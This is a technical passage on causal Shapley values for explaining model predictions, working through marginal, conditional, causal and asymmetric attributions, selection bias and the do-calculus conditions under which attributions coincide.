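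*Causal Inference Under Interference And Network Uncertainty* (2019) describes the process as a Gibbs sampler, a procedure that updates one variable at a time. It draws a new $X_1$ from the distribution of $X_1$ given the current $X_2$, then a new $X_2$ from the distribution of $X_2$ given the new $X_1$, and repeats. In the long run, the pairs follow the joint distribution $P(X_1, X_2)$. An intervention replaces one step of the procedure. If the step for $X_1$ becomes "set $X_1$ to 2", every later draw of $X_2$ comes from $P(X_2 \mid X_1 = 2)$, which has a mean of 1. Setting $X_1$ then has the same effect on the distribution of $X_2$ as observing it, and the causal shares are (1, 5). *Contribution to discussion of paper by Lauritzen and Richardson* (Green, 2001) calls this link between replacing a step and ordinary conditioning central to Lauritzen and Richardson's argument.

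The result does not carry over to every kind of feedback. Suppose that each feature responds to the other through an ordinary equation,

$$X_1 = 0.27X_2 + U_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.27X_1 + U_2,$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent noise terms with equal variance. Solving the two equations gives an observed slope of about 0.5, as before. But setting $X_1$ to 2 raises the mean of $X_2$ by only 0.54, because the observed slope also includes the influence of $X_2$ on $X_1$. The causal shares are then about (0.54, 5.46), which is neither the marginal nor the conditional answer.

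Heskes and colleagues call this model "the cycle". In their supplement, they derive its values from a version of rule 2 for graphs with loops, which Forré and Mooij (2019) prove in *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias*. This version adds a node for the intervention, with an arrow into $X_1$, and applies only if observing $X_1$ blocks every path from that node to $X_2$. This condition fails if the loop consists of two ordinary arrows. The arrows from the intervention node and $X_2$ then meet at $X_1$, so observing $X_1$ opens a path between them. The shares of (1, 5) are therefore correct for the equilibrium process that Lauritzen and Richardson describe, but not for feedback loops in general.

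Whether obesity and sleep apnoea behave like a Gibbs sampler is an empirical question, and they may also have hidden common causes. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) develops graphs for equilibrium systems with hidden common causes. From here on, including in the full comparison below, "mutual interaction" means the equilibrium process.

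| Model | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Fork | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (0, 6) |
| Common cause | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (0, 6) |
| Mutual interaction | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |

### Why the fork agrees with the marginal values

The fork is in the same group as the common cause, even though one of its features influences the other, because this influence never reaches the prediction. Setting $X_2$ changes $X_1$, but the model does not use $X_1$. Setting $X_1$ would affect the prediction if it changed $X_2$, but the arrow runs from $X_2$ to $X_1$.

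The agreement ends when the model uses both features. The supplement by Heskes and colleagues gives formulas for any linear model $f = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$. Take $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 2$, so that the prediction for the same case is 8. Suppose that $\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid x_2] = 0.5x_2$, as it could be for two normally distributed features with equal variances. The marginal shares are now (2, 6) and the conditional shares are (2.25, 5.75).

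| Model | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Causal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 6 | (3, 5) |
| Fork | 2 | 7.5 | (1.25, 6.75) |
| Common cause | 2 | 6 | (2, 6) |
| Mutual interaction | 4 | 7.5 | (2.25, 5.75) |

In the fork, setting $X_2$ to 3 raises the mean of $X_1$ to 1.5, and the model's output now depends on $X_1$, so $v(\{2\})$ is 7.5 instead of 6. The four causal explanations give four different attributions. Only the common cause still matches the marginal values, and only mutual interaction still matches the conditional ones. The chain's earlier match with the conditional values also arose because the model did not use $X_1$.

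The causal structure can matter even when marginal and conditional values agree, as an example from Sijben shows. $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $X_1$ causes $X_2$, which is an exact copy of it, and the model is $f = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. At (1, 1), the marginal and conditional shares are both (1/4, 1/4). The causal shares are (3/8, 1/8), because setting $X_1$ changes both inputs, while setting $X_2$ changes only $X_2$.

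Another of her examples combines both kinds of dependence. A hidden cause makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ identical, $X_1$ alone determines $X_3$, and the model outputs $x_3$. When all three features equal 1, the marginal rule gives the whole 1/2 to $X_3$, and the conditional rule gives 1/6 to each feature. The causal rule gives 1/4 to $X_1$, nothing to $X_2$ and 1/4 to $X_3$. Because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical in every row, only causal knowledge from outside the data can justify treating them differently.

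### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues also give an exact formula for splitting each causal share into a direct and an indirect effect. Suppose that the features in $S$ are already fixed, feature $i$ comes next, and the features in $R$ are still open. The split uses an intermediate quantity,

$$m = \mathbb{E}[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}, X_R) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],$$

which is the expected prediction when the model receives the value of feature $i$ but the features in $R$ have not yet responded to it. The direct effect is $m - v(S)$ and the indirect effect is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - m$. Averaging each part over the orders gives the split of the Shapley value.

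In the chain with $f = 2x_2$, suppose $X_1$ comes first. Its direct effect is 0, because the model does not use $X_1$ and $m = 0$ until $X_2$ responds. When $X_2$ responds, the expected prediction rises from 0 to 2, and this increase is the indirect effect. If $X_1$ comes last, both effects are 0, so $X_1$ has an average direct effect of 0 and an average indirect effect of 1. The direct effect of $X_2$ is 6 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, which averages to 5, and it has no indirect effect.

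Mutual interaction gives the same split as the chain. In the fork and the common cause, the whole 6 is a direct effect of $X_2$. Conditional values can be split similarly by observing features instead of setting them, which gives $X_1$ an "indirect effect" of 1 in all four models. But in the fork and the common cause, $X_1$ has no causal route to the prediction that could produce this effect.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected to the split in the paper by Heskes and colleagues. One suspected that the intermediate quantity made no difference and that the indirect effect was always zero. That is true of marginal values, for which $m$ equals $v(S \cup \{i\})$, but the chain is a counterexample for causal values. The same reviewer thought the paper didn't justify intervening on the fixed features. The justification depends on whether the user wants to know about changes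 in the world.

Another reviewer found the idea inspiring but pointed out that it doesn't extend in any obvious way to more causal paths. This is a more serious limitation. If education raises a predicted salary through both seniority and the choice of employer, the formula combines both routes into one indirect effect. An auditor who considers one route fair and the other unfair would need a separate effect for each.

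The direct effect of $X_2$ is 5 in the chain and 6 in the fork, even though the model treats $x_2$ identically in both. In the chain, fixing $X_1$ first raises the expected value of $X_2$ from 0 to 1, so learning that $X_2$ is 3 is a smaller change. The shares must add up to 6, so $X_2$ loses whatever $X_1$ gains. The weather's share in the bike example falls from 22 to 13 for the same reason. A direct effect in this sense therefore depends on the causal structure as well as the model, and it need not equal the marginal share.

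Causal shares also describe average influence rather than what happened in a particular case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* criticises them for this, using the example of a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects all women. When a woman with bad credit applies, the bank rejects her without checking her score, so her gender is the reason. But if gender and credit are independent, causal Shapley values divide the rejection equally between them, because fixing either "woman" or "bad credit" alone reduces the chance of approval to zero.

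### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) put causal knowledge into the order in which features enter, not into the value function. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, they replace the equal weighting of orders with a probability distribution $w$ over them:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\{j : \pi(j) \le \pi(i)\}) - v(\{j : \pi(j) < \pi(i)\})\bigr],$$

where $\pi(j)$ is the position of feature $j$ in the order $\pi$. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Any other choice of $w$ preserves efficiency, linearity and the null-player property but generally gives up symmetry. They give it up on purpose. If one feature completely determines another, an analyst may want to credit the cause and give nothing to the effect, even though the two carry the same information.

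To favour root causes, $w$ gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects and no weight to the others. In the chain, the only such order is $X_1$, $X_2$, so $X_1$ gets $v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing) = 2$ and $X_2$ gets $6 - 2 = 4$. The opposite weighting, which favours immediate causes, allows only the order $X_2$, $X_1$ and gives (0, 6). The symmetric answer, (1, 5), is the average of the two.

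Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function throughout, but the same weighting works with the causal one. Bucur, a co-author of the causal Shapley paper, compares the two versions in his slides, *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*. With the numbers used here, the results that favour root causes are:

| Model | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
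| Fork | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Common cause | (1, 5) | (0, 6) |
| Mutual interaction | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |

The versions differ only for the common cause. In that model, as in mutual interaction, neither feature comes before the other, so both orders get equal weight. The conditional version uses causal knowledge only to weight the orders, so equal weights reduce it to ordinary conditional values, which give $X_1$ credit it should not receive. Separating the two models also requires knowing whether confounding affects each group of unordered features. Jullum and colleagues explain that users of the shapr package must specify this for causal values.

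The problem can affect real applications. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, including education, occupation and marital status. They averaged the attributions over the data to measure how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy, because it predicts many of the later features. This is useful evidence that the model's predictions depend heavily on sex, directly or through features correlated with it, but weaker evidence about the effect of sex, because the four early features have no order among themselves. If men and women in the data differ in age, some of the value attributed to sex may be due to age.

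With a causal value function, the choice for a chain is between (1, 5) and (2, 4). Heskes and colleagues think the choice depends on the context. The symmetric version covers both the case where someone sets the season before the temperature and the reverse, and they suggest that people judge causes by sampling scenarios in a similar way. For events that happen in sequence, they cite other psychological theories in which people mainly credit the root cause, which favours the asymmetric version.

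In the asymmetric version, adding an arrow can change the shares even when it represents no causal influence. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also raised this practical drawback. In the first bike example, the weather and the time of day are independent, and the shares are 25 bikes for dry weather and 15 for the afternoon. If an analyst draws an arrow from the time of day to the weather, the afternoon must come first, and the shares change to 30 and 10, although the forecasts and the data are the same. Symmetric causal values stay at 25 and 15, and they change only gradually as the influence becomes stronger. This seems a good reason to prefer them when the analyst is unsure whether an arrow exists.

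### A claimed link between causal and conditional values

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that conditional values invent causal effects out of correlations. He takes chains and forks in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and gives their causal shares as

$$\phi_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_2 = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}),$$

where $v$ is the conditional value function. He swaps the features for graphs in which $X_2$ influences $X_1$. The average of the two results is always the conditional Shapley value. With the numbers above, the two directions give (2, 4) and (0, 6), and their average is indeed (1, 5). Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule creates an arrow in each direction between correlated features and averages the consequences.

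However, the formulas are for asymmetric values. Rozenfeld says that Frye and colleagues and Heskes and colleagues both change the weights of the orders, but the main proposal of Heskes and colleagues keeps the weights equal and changes $v$. Their symmetric causal shares are (1, 5) for the chain and (0, 6) for the fork. These average to (0.5, 5.5), halfway between the marginal and conditional values. The shares for the fork don't match the conditional values, and those for the chain match only because the model ignores $X_1$.

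The identity does not support the conclusion either. With two features, a Shapley value is by definition the average over two orders, so assigning one order to each direction of the arrow and then averaging gives back the Shapley value for any value function. The identity also holds for the marginal rule, where it is not evidence that the rule adds a causal arrow between the features.

Rozenfeld is still right about the common cause, where the conditional rule gives $X_1$ a share of 1 although setting $X_1$ would leave the prediction unchanged. But he also calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed whenever features are correlated and recommends marginal values instead. That is too general for questions about interventions in the world. Under mutual interaction, the conditional values are the causal ones, and in the chain the marginal rule is wrong because it gives no share to a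 feature whose change would move the prediction.

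## Dependence produced by selecting the data

Two features can also be correlated because both affected which cases entered the data, even if neither influences the other and they have no common cause. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. Suppose that two diseases are unrelated in the general population and that either one can put a person in hospital. A patient without the first disease is then more likely to have the second than a patient with the first, because something must have put them in hospital. The diseases are therefore negatively correlated among hospital patients.

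Records from the first COVID-19 outbreaks in China and Italy gave the age and country of infected people and whether they died. Age was correlated with country, and von Kügelgen and colleagues, who analysed the records in 2021, drew an arrow from country to age. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) object in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* that assigning people to countries at random would not change their ages. Selection can explain the correlation without an arrow, because the records cover only infected people, and both age and country may affect the risk of infection. The two countries may also have had different age distributions before the outbreak, which the paper treats as the result of an earlier selection, on being alive in early 2020.

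### One correlation and three interventions

Suppose half of the people who apply to a lender have a permanent job ($X_1 = 1$), half own a home ($X_2 = 1$), and the two are independent. The lender approves anyone who has at least one of them. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, but those with neither are rejected, so each of the other three kinds makes up a third of the borrowers. Two thirds of all borrowers own a home, compared with half of those with a permanent job and all of those without one.

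A model trained on the borrowers outputs $f = x_2$, a score of 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. Take a borrower with both a job and a home. Their score is 1 and the average borrower's is 2/3, which leaves 1/3 to divide. As in the earlier example of a model that ignores $X_1$, the choice of rule affects only $v(\{1\})$, and the shares are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr], \qquad \phi_2 = 1 - v(\varnothing) - \phi_1.$$

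The marginal rule draws home ownership from all borrowers, so $v(\{1\})$ is 2/3 and the shares are (0, 1/3). The conditional rule draws it from borrowers with a permanent job, so $v(\{1\})$ is 1/2 and the shares are (−1/12, 5/12). The job's share is negative under the conditional rule because borrowers with a permanent job are less likely to own a home.

The causal rule requires the expected score after someone sets $X_1$ to 1, which could mean three things here. One is that every existing borrower gets a permanent job. Nobody gains or loses a home, and the group stays the same because the lender has already approved its members. Two thirds still own a home, so the causal shares equal the marginal ones.

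If every *applicant* gets a permanent job before the lender decides, the lender approves them all, including those who would otherwise have had neither a job nor a home. Only half of this larger group own a home, and $v(\{1\})$ falls to 1/2. The causal shares now equal the conditional ones. Let $K = 1$ mean that a case is kept in the data. Rule 2 of the do-calculus allows us to exchange setting for observing,

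$$P(x_2 \mid do(x_1), K = 1) = P(x_2 \mid x_1, K = 1),$$

because no open path connects $X_1$ and $X_2$ once the arrows out of $X_1$ are gone, even though we condition on $K$.

The user may also want to know about all applicants, whether or not the lender approves them. Half of them own a home, and the intervention does not change that, so $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(\{1\})$ are both 1/2. The job's attribution is therefore 0. The attribution to home ownership is 1/2 instead of 1/3 because the score of 1 is further from the applicants' average than from the borrowers'.

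| Who gets the job, and when | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | Causal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers, after approval | 2/3 | 2/3 | (0, 1/3) |
| Applicants, before approval, counting only those approved | 2/3 | 1/2 | (−1/12, 5/12) |
| All applicants, approved or not | 1/2 | 1/2 | (0, 1/2) |

### Matching the intervention to the question

Experiments usually intervene on subjects who have already been selected. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of drug trials, which enrol people who already have the disease, and app companies, which test changes on people who already use the app. It shows the consequences in a made-up study of Alzheimer's patients. Blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the population, each uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 on some scale, but the study enrols only people for whom the two add up to at least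 3. A treatment then lowers the patients' glucose without affecting their hearing, so the distribution of hearing among them does not change.

In the example, the treatment changes the distribution of hearing *given* glucose but not the distribution of hearing itself, because people are treated after they enrol. The obvious causal graph for this study has arrows from glucose and hearing into a selection variable. If we add the treatment as a cause of glucose, the graph implies the opposite result, because it describes treatment before enrolment. Dai and colleagues show that a standard algorithm for learning causal graphs would conclude that hearing influences glucose if it were applied to these data without allowing for selection.

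They consider interventions before selection much rarer, and give the example of a social programme for newborns in which researchers observe the participants only later in life. This is probably true of experiments, but lenders and universities publish their criteria, and people often try to meet them before applying. A local employment scheme would likewise give applicants jobs before the lender decides whether to approve them, so the conditional values are the right ones for a lender that wants to know how the scheme would affect its future loan book. These values don't measure effects on individuals, though. In the example, the scheme changes nobody's score, and the average falls because the lender accepts people it would have turned away.

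When the lender uses the model on new applications, both the baseline and the left-out features should come from the whole population of applicants. The lender trained the model on borrowers, but the model now scores people whom the lender may reject. Taking the baseline of 2/3 from the borrowers and the value of 1/2 from the applicants would wrongly give the job a share of −1/12, although neither its effect on home ownership nor its effect on approval is part of the question.

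The borrowers' data do not directly show how many applicants own a home, so the analyst needs either data on applicants or knowledge of how the lender selects borrowers. In this example, knowing the approval rule is enough. The lender approves everyone with a permanent job, so the rate of home ownership among borrowers with permanent jobs, 1/2, is also the rate among applicants with permanent jobs. It is also the rate among all applicants, because the two features are unrelated among applicants. Chen and his co-authors cite work by Bareinboim and others on when such rates can be recovered from selected data, which relies on explicit assumptions about the selection process.

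The other difficulty is the model's output for people absent from its training data. The model $f = 1 - x_1 + x_1x_2$ agrees with $x_2$ on every kind of borrower, so the lender could not tell which of the two models it has by testing on the borrowers' data. But $f$ gives a score of 1 to applicants with neither a job nor a home. The shares for the borrower with both stay the same under the two interventions that concern borrowers. In the whole population, the average score rises to 3/4 and the shares become (−1/8, 3/8).

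### If the job also influences home ownership

The match between causal and marginal values after selection depended on the job having no influence on home ownership. Suppose instead that three quarters of applicants with a permanent job own a home, compared with a quarter of other applicants, and that the job causes the whole difference. Half of applicants still have a permanent job, so of every eight, three have both the job and a home, one has only the job, one has only a home and three have neither. The lender approves the five who have at least one of the two. Four of them own a home, so the average score among borrowers is 4/5.

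If every applicant had a permanent job, three quarters of them would own a home instead of half, and the causal shares are 1/8 for the job and 3/8 for home ownership. Marginal values computed from the same applicants would be 0 for the job and 1/2 for home ownership, because they miss the job's influence on home ownership.

Now suppose that applicants get their jobs before approval, early enough to affect whether they buy a home. The lender approves all of them, and 3/4 own a home. This equals the rate among borrowers who have a permanent job, so the conditional values are still correct, and the shares are (−1/40, 9/40). The job's share is negative, even though a job makes people more likely to own a home, because the comparison is with the existing borrowers, of whom 4/5 own one.

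After approval, the percentages no longer determine the job's attribution. One approved borrower in five lacks a permanent job, and all of these borrowers own homes. The value of $v(\{1\})$ depends on whether they would still own homes if they had permanent jobs. If a job never stops anyone from owning a home, $v(\{1\})$ stays at 4/5 and the job's attribution is 0. But a permanent job might have taken all of these people to a city where they would rent, in which case $v(\{1\})$ is 3/5 and the job's attribution is −1/10. Both possibilities produce the same data and have the same causal graph.

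The question has become a **counterfactual**: it concerns what would have happened to particular people, given what did happen to them. Writing $X_2(1)$ for the value that $X_2$ would take if someone set $X_1$ to 1, the two interventions involving borrowers require different distributions:

- after selection, $P(X_2(1) \mid K = 1)$, where $K$ depends on the features as they originally were;
- before selection, $P(X_2 \mid do(X_1 = 1), K = 1)$, where $K$ depends on the features as they are after the intervention.

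Selecting cases before an intervention can give a very different result from selecting them afterward. In an example from Chen and his co-authors, a treatment $T$ affects an intermediate variable $X$, and both affect an outcome $Y$. For a numerical version, let $X = 2T + \text{noise}$ and $Y = X + T + \text{noise}$, and select the cases where $X$ has one particular value. If we select first and then change $T$ from 0 to 1 in those cases, $X$ rises by 2 and $Y$ rises by 3. If we change $T$ first and then select the cases with that value of $X$, the average of $Y$ differs by only 1, because the selection holds $X$ constant. Chen and his co-authors also prove that the order makes no difference for a variable that does not influence selection, directly or through other variables, so an analyst needs to consider the order only for features that helped determine which cases entered the data.

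An influence between features can also invalidate relationships estimated before the intervention. Dai and colleagues describe an ecologist who studies fields with pest problems. Shrubs attract birds, birds eat pests, and shrubs have no other effect on pests. In the original data, shrubs and pests are independent given the number of birds. After the ecologist plants more shrubs in the same fields, shrubs and pests are dependent even given the number of birds.

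Selection on pests causes this. The fields entered the study because something had let pests thrive, such as a shortage of birds or favourable soil, so the unmeasured influences on birds and on pests are correlated among the chosen fields. These influences persist after the planting, and the new number of birds reflects both them and the new shrubs. A field that has few birds despite many shrubs therefore probably differs from the others in ways that also affect pests. A causal Shapley calculation that used the original relationship between birds and pests would give the wrong expected number of pests after the planting.

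### Selection in causal graphs

The most explicit way to draw selection is as its own variable, with arrows from everything that affects entry into the data. *A Bayesian Method for Causal Modeling and Discovery Under Selection* (2013) does this for patients at a fatigue clinic. Its selection variable can take several values when cases enter through different clinics. The variable can also have arrows out of it, since selection may change people. In the lending example, approval could enable someone to buy a home.

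Researchers often don't know the selection process well enough to draw it. In 2002, Richardson and Spirtes introduced maximal ancestral graphs, which leave out hidden and selection variables but record their consequences in the remaining edges. An edge has a plain end, or tail, at a variable that influences either the variable at the other end or selection, and an arrowhead at a variable that influences neither. An undirected edge has two tails, and since these graphs exclude feedback, it indicates that both variables influence selection. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) interprets its output this way, taking two tails to suggest selection and two arrowheads to suggest a hidden common cause.

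The undirected edge can easily mislead readers who know the literature on causal Shapley values. Lauritzen and Richardson use it for features that influence each other and have reached equilibrium, while Heskes and colleagues use it for any features with no causal order among them. An undirected edge can therefore mean selection, feedback or an unspecified dependence, depending on the kind of graph.

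Chen and his co-authors prefer a different notation because causal effects are hard to read from a maximal ancestral graph and its standard theory cannot handle counterfactuals. They represent selection by a bidirected edge, $X_1 \leftrightarrow X_2$, which usually stands for a hidden common cause. Their procedure for removing the selection variable from a causal model has three steps:

1. Merge the background causes that selection has made dependent. In the lending example, these are the separate causes of having a job and of owning a home.
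2. Replace their original distribution with their distribution among the selected cases. The merged cause now produces "job only", "home only" and "both" a third of the time each.
3. Remove the selection variable and leave the equations for the other variables as they are.

The merged cause acts like the hidden variable $Z$ in earlier examples. Chen and co-authors prove that the new model reproduces both the data on the selected cases and the effects of intervening on those cases after selection. So for existing borrowers, selection behaves like confounding, because the features are correlated but setting one does not affect the other. As with any hidden common cause, the left-out features must keep their joint distribution.

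Their example of a car mechanic illustrates the difference between seeing and setting a value. A car starts if both its battery and its starter motor work. Suppose that each fails independently in 10% of cars, and that only cars that won't start come to the garage. If the mechanic *sees* that a car's battery is fine, the starter must be broken, so the car can't start. If she *replaces* the battery in every car that comes in, the 47% whose only fault was the battery will start. If owners replaced their batteries before any car came in, only cars with broken starters would reach the garage, just as all the cars she sees with good batteries have broken starters.

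A bidirected edge cannot represent this last kind of intervention. Chen and his co-authors show that, in general, no ordinary causal model without a selection variable gives the right answers for interventions that precede selection. To avoid confusion, they mark every variable that influences selection as unsuitable for intervention in the reduced model. We can still ask about existing borrowers if we distinguish the features by date. A borrower's job at the time of application influenced approval and can no longer be changed, but their job today did not influence approval, so setting it is an ordinary intervention. If today's job might influence today's home ownership, the lender could find out by experimenting on existing borrowers, whereas the old data could only narrow the answer to a range.

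Dai and colleagues build the same distinction into their graphs by drawing two copies of every variable that the intervention can affect, one for before the intervention and one for after. Both copies share their background causes, and only the earlier copy has an arrow to selection.

### Choosing a label for selected features

Heskes and colleagues do not include selection among their explanations for dependent features. In their method, the user places features in a partial causal order. Features with no order among them form a chain component, and the user states whether the dependence within it comes from confounding or from mutual interaction. A user whose features are dependent because of selection has to choose one of these two labels.

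If selection is the only source of the dependence, the correct label depends on whether the intervention happens before or after selection. Setting one feature after selection does not change the others, so "confounding" gives the right values. If the intervention happens before selection, "mutual interaction" gives the right values, because setting either a job or a home changes how common the other is among the people the lender approves, even though neither influences the other. For example, if everyone owned a home before applying, half of the borrowers would have a permanent job instead of two thirds. For questions about the whole population, the choice of data matters more than the choice of label. Among all applicants in the original example, the two features are independent and either label gives (0, 1/2).

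Neither label is enough when features also influence one another. In the earlier example, a permanent job helps people to buy a home. If the model uses both features, we need the proportion of borrowers who would have a permanent job if every applicant owned a home before approval. The lender would approve all of them, and half would have a permanent job, since owning a home does not affect employment. Among the actual borrowers, the proportion with a permanent job is 4/5 overall and 3/4 among homeowners. The method would use one of these figures, whichever order and label the user chose, and both are far too high. To get the right answer, the user would need data on the applicants or a model of how the lender approves them.

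## The conditions under which causal and marginal attributions are equal

With two features, we can work out the causal values from the graph by hand. For more features, Heskes and colleagues prove a formula, their Theorem 1, that needs only the partial causal order and the label for each chain component. It expresses every interventional distribution in terms of ordinary conditional distributions, which can be compared with the marginal ones.

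### A formula for chain components

The parents of a chain component $\tau$, written $pa(\tau)$, are the features in earlier components that have arrows into it. If the user knows only the order of the components, every earlier feature counts as a parent. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per component:

$$P(X) = \prod_{\tau} P(X_\tau \mid X_{pa(\tau)}).$$

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the components labelled as confounding and $\mathcal{M}$ those labelled as mutual interaction. For any coalition $S$, the theorem gives the distribution of the left-out features as

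$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(x_S)) = \prod_{\tau \in \mathcal{C}} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau) \cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(\tau) \cap S}) \times \prod_{\tau \in \mathcal{M}} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau) \cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(\tau) \cap S},\, x_{\tau \cap S}).$$

In both products, the left-out features of a component respond to the component's parents. The products differ only in the final term, $x_{\tau \cap S}$, which appears under mutual interaction but not under confounding and makes the left-out features also respond to fixed features of the same component.

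The theorem assumes that the causal order is right and that no hidden cause links features in different components. It also assumes that any dependence between features in the same component that the component's parents don't explain comes entirely from hidden common causes or entirely from mutual interaction. It has no separate label for selection.

The proof applies the rules of the do-calculus to one component at a time.

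1. The product rule of probability splits the left-hand side into one factor per component, each conditional on the left-out features of earlier components. Rule 1 removes all of those except the parents. Each factor is now $P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau) \cap \bar S}, do(x_S))$.
2. Rule 3 removes the interventions on later components, which cannot influence $\tau$. It also removes the interventions on earlier features that are not parents, because these can influence $\tau$ only through parents whose values the factor already includes.
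3. No hidden cause links the parents to $\tau$, so rule 2 allows us to observe the fixed parents instead of setting them.
4. The interventions on the component's own fixed features, $do(x_{\tau \cap S})$, remain. Under confounding, setting these features cuts them off from the hidden cause and leaves no path to the rest of the component, so rule 3 removes the interventions. Under mutual interaction, rule 2 replaces them with observations.

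The last replacement is valid only for Lauritzen and Richardson's equilibrium process. Teh and colleagues summarise this as a process in which each component's equilibrium depends on the values of its parents. Lauritzen and Richardson had already extended the intervention formula from ordinary causal graphs to chain graphs, which *On a hypergraph probabilistic graphical model* (2018) restates. Heskes and colleagues add the separate treatment of confounded components.

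They apply the theorem to bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Their order starts with the trend, which is the number of days since January 2011. The season comes next, represented by the cosine and sine of the time of year, and then four weather variables: temperature, felt temperature, wind speed and humidity. They label the season component as confounding and the weather component as mutual interaction. If the coalition contains the cosine and the temperature, the theorem draws the other features from

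$$P(\text{trend})\; P(\text{sine} \mid \text{trend})\; P(\text{felt temperature, wind, humidity} \mid \text{trend, cosine, sine, temperature}).$$

Setting the temperature therefore changes the rest of the weather but not the season, which is sensible. The labels are less convincing, because Heskes and colleagues say they don't know how the weather variables affect one another, so the label for that component is a guess. Neither label describes the cosine and sine, which are both calculated from the date. A cosine of −1 means 1 January, when the sine has to be 0, but the formula draws the sine independently of the fixed cosine and can produce pairs that match no date. Treating the season as a single feature would avoid this.

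### The corollaries

If all features belong to one confounded component, the component has no parents and the formula reduces to $P(X_{\bar S})$. Causal values then equal marginal values, as Heskes and colleagues state in their first corollary. This corollary covers the argument by Janzing and colleagues for interventions on a model's inputs. Taufiq and colleagues therefore describe marginal values as a special case of causal ones. The result also holds for several confounded components with no arrows between them, because the components are independent and the product of their separate distributions is $P(X_{\bar S})$.

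If all features belong to one component with mutual interaction, the formula reduces to $P(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$, and causal values equal conditional values (the second corollary).

A third corollary is that the causal and conditional versions of asymmetric Shapley values are equal if no component is confounded. These values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. No feature therefore joins the coalition before its causes, so observing the coalition cannot provide information about any left-out cause. This explains why the two versions were equal earlier for the chain, the fork and mutual interaction, and differed only for the common cause.

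The corollaries describe extreme cases in which every feature has the same relationship to every other. Most datasets contain some confounding and some causal influence among features, so we need to know how much influence there can be while the causal and marginal attributions remain equal.

### Distributions, value functions and Shapley values

Causal and marginal attributions can agree in three senses, and a claim that they "coincide" may mean any of them.

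| What is equal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Distributions | $P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(x_S)) = P(X_{\bar S})$ for every coalition $S$ |
| Value functions | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ for every coalition $S$ |
| Shapley values | $\phi_i$ is the same under both rules for every feature $i$ |

Equal distributions give equal averages of the model's output, and therefore equal value functions. Shapley values depend only on the value function, so they are equal too.

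Neither implication holds in reverse. In the earlier fork with the model $f = 2x_2$, setting $X_2$ changes the distribution of $X_1$, but the value functions are equal because the model ignores $X_1$. Shapley values can also be equal when the value functions differ, because there are only $n$ Shapley values for $n$ features. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes that value functions on $n$ features form a space of dimension $2^n - 1$ once $v(\varnothing)$ is set to zero. With ten features, there are therefore $1{,}023 - 10 = 1{,}013$ independent ways to change $v$ without changing any Shapley value.

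The distinction matters if someone retrains the model. Equal distributions guarantee equal attributions for every model that uses these features. If setting some feature changes the distribution of the others, the value functions differ for at least one model, such as one that outputs 1 in a region that has become more likely and 0 elsewhere. Value functions or Shapley values that are equal for one model may therefore differ after retraining, even if the process that generates the data stays the same.

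### Influence on features that the model uses

The fork suggests a much wider condition than the first corollary. Causal and marginal values are equal if *no feature causes another feature that the model uses*. "Causes" includes indirect influence, even through variables that are not features.

To prove this, let $U$ be the set of features that the model uses. For a coalition $S$, the output depends only on the fixed values and on the left-out features in $U$, which we can write as $X_{U \setminus S}$. By assumption, nothing in $S$ causes any of them. Now delete the arrows into $S$, as rule 3 requires. Any remaining path from $S$ to $U \setminus S$ starts with an arrow out of $S$. If every arrow on the path pointed forwards, a feature in $S$ would cause a feature in $U \setminus S$, which the condition rules out. So two arrows must meet head to head at a common effect, and since nobody has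 observed that effect, the path is blocked. It follows that

$$P(X_{U \setminus S} \mid do(x_S)) = P(X_{U \setminus S}),$$

and the two value functions are equal for every coalition.

This result doesn't require chain components. Hidden causes may link any combination of features, and a feature may cause others as long as the model doesn't use those others. An analyst can therefore justify a causal reading of marginal values without knowing the whole causal graph, by checking that no other feature influences any feature the model uses.

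*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives a similar condition for a single coalition, which is that no left-out feature is a descendant of a fixed one. The paper illustrates it with a less rigid version of the bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects women. Approval is now a matter of probability:

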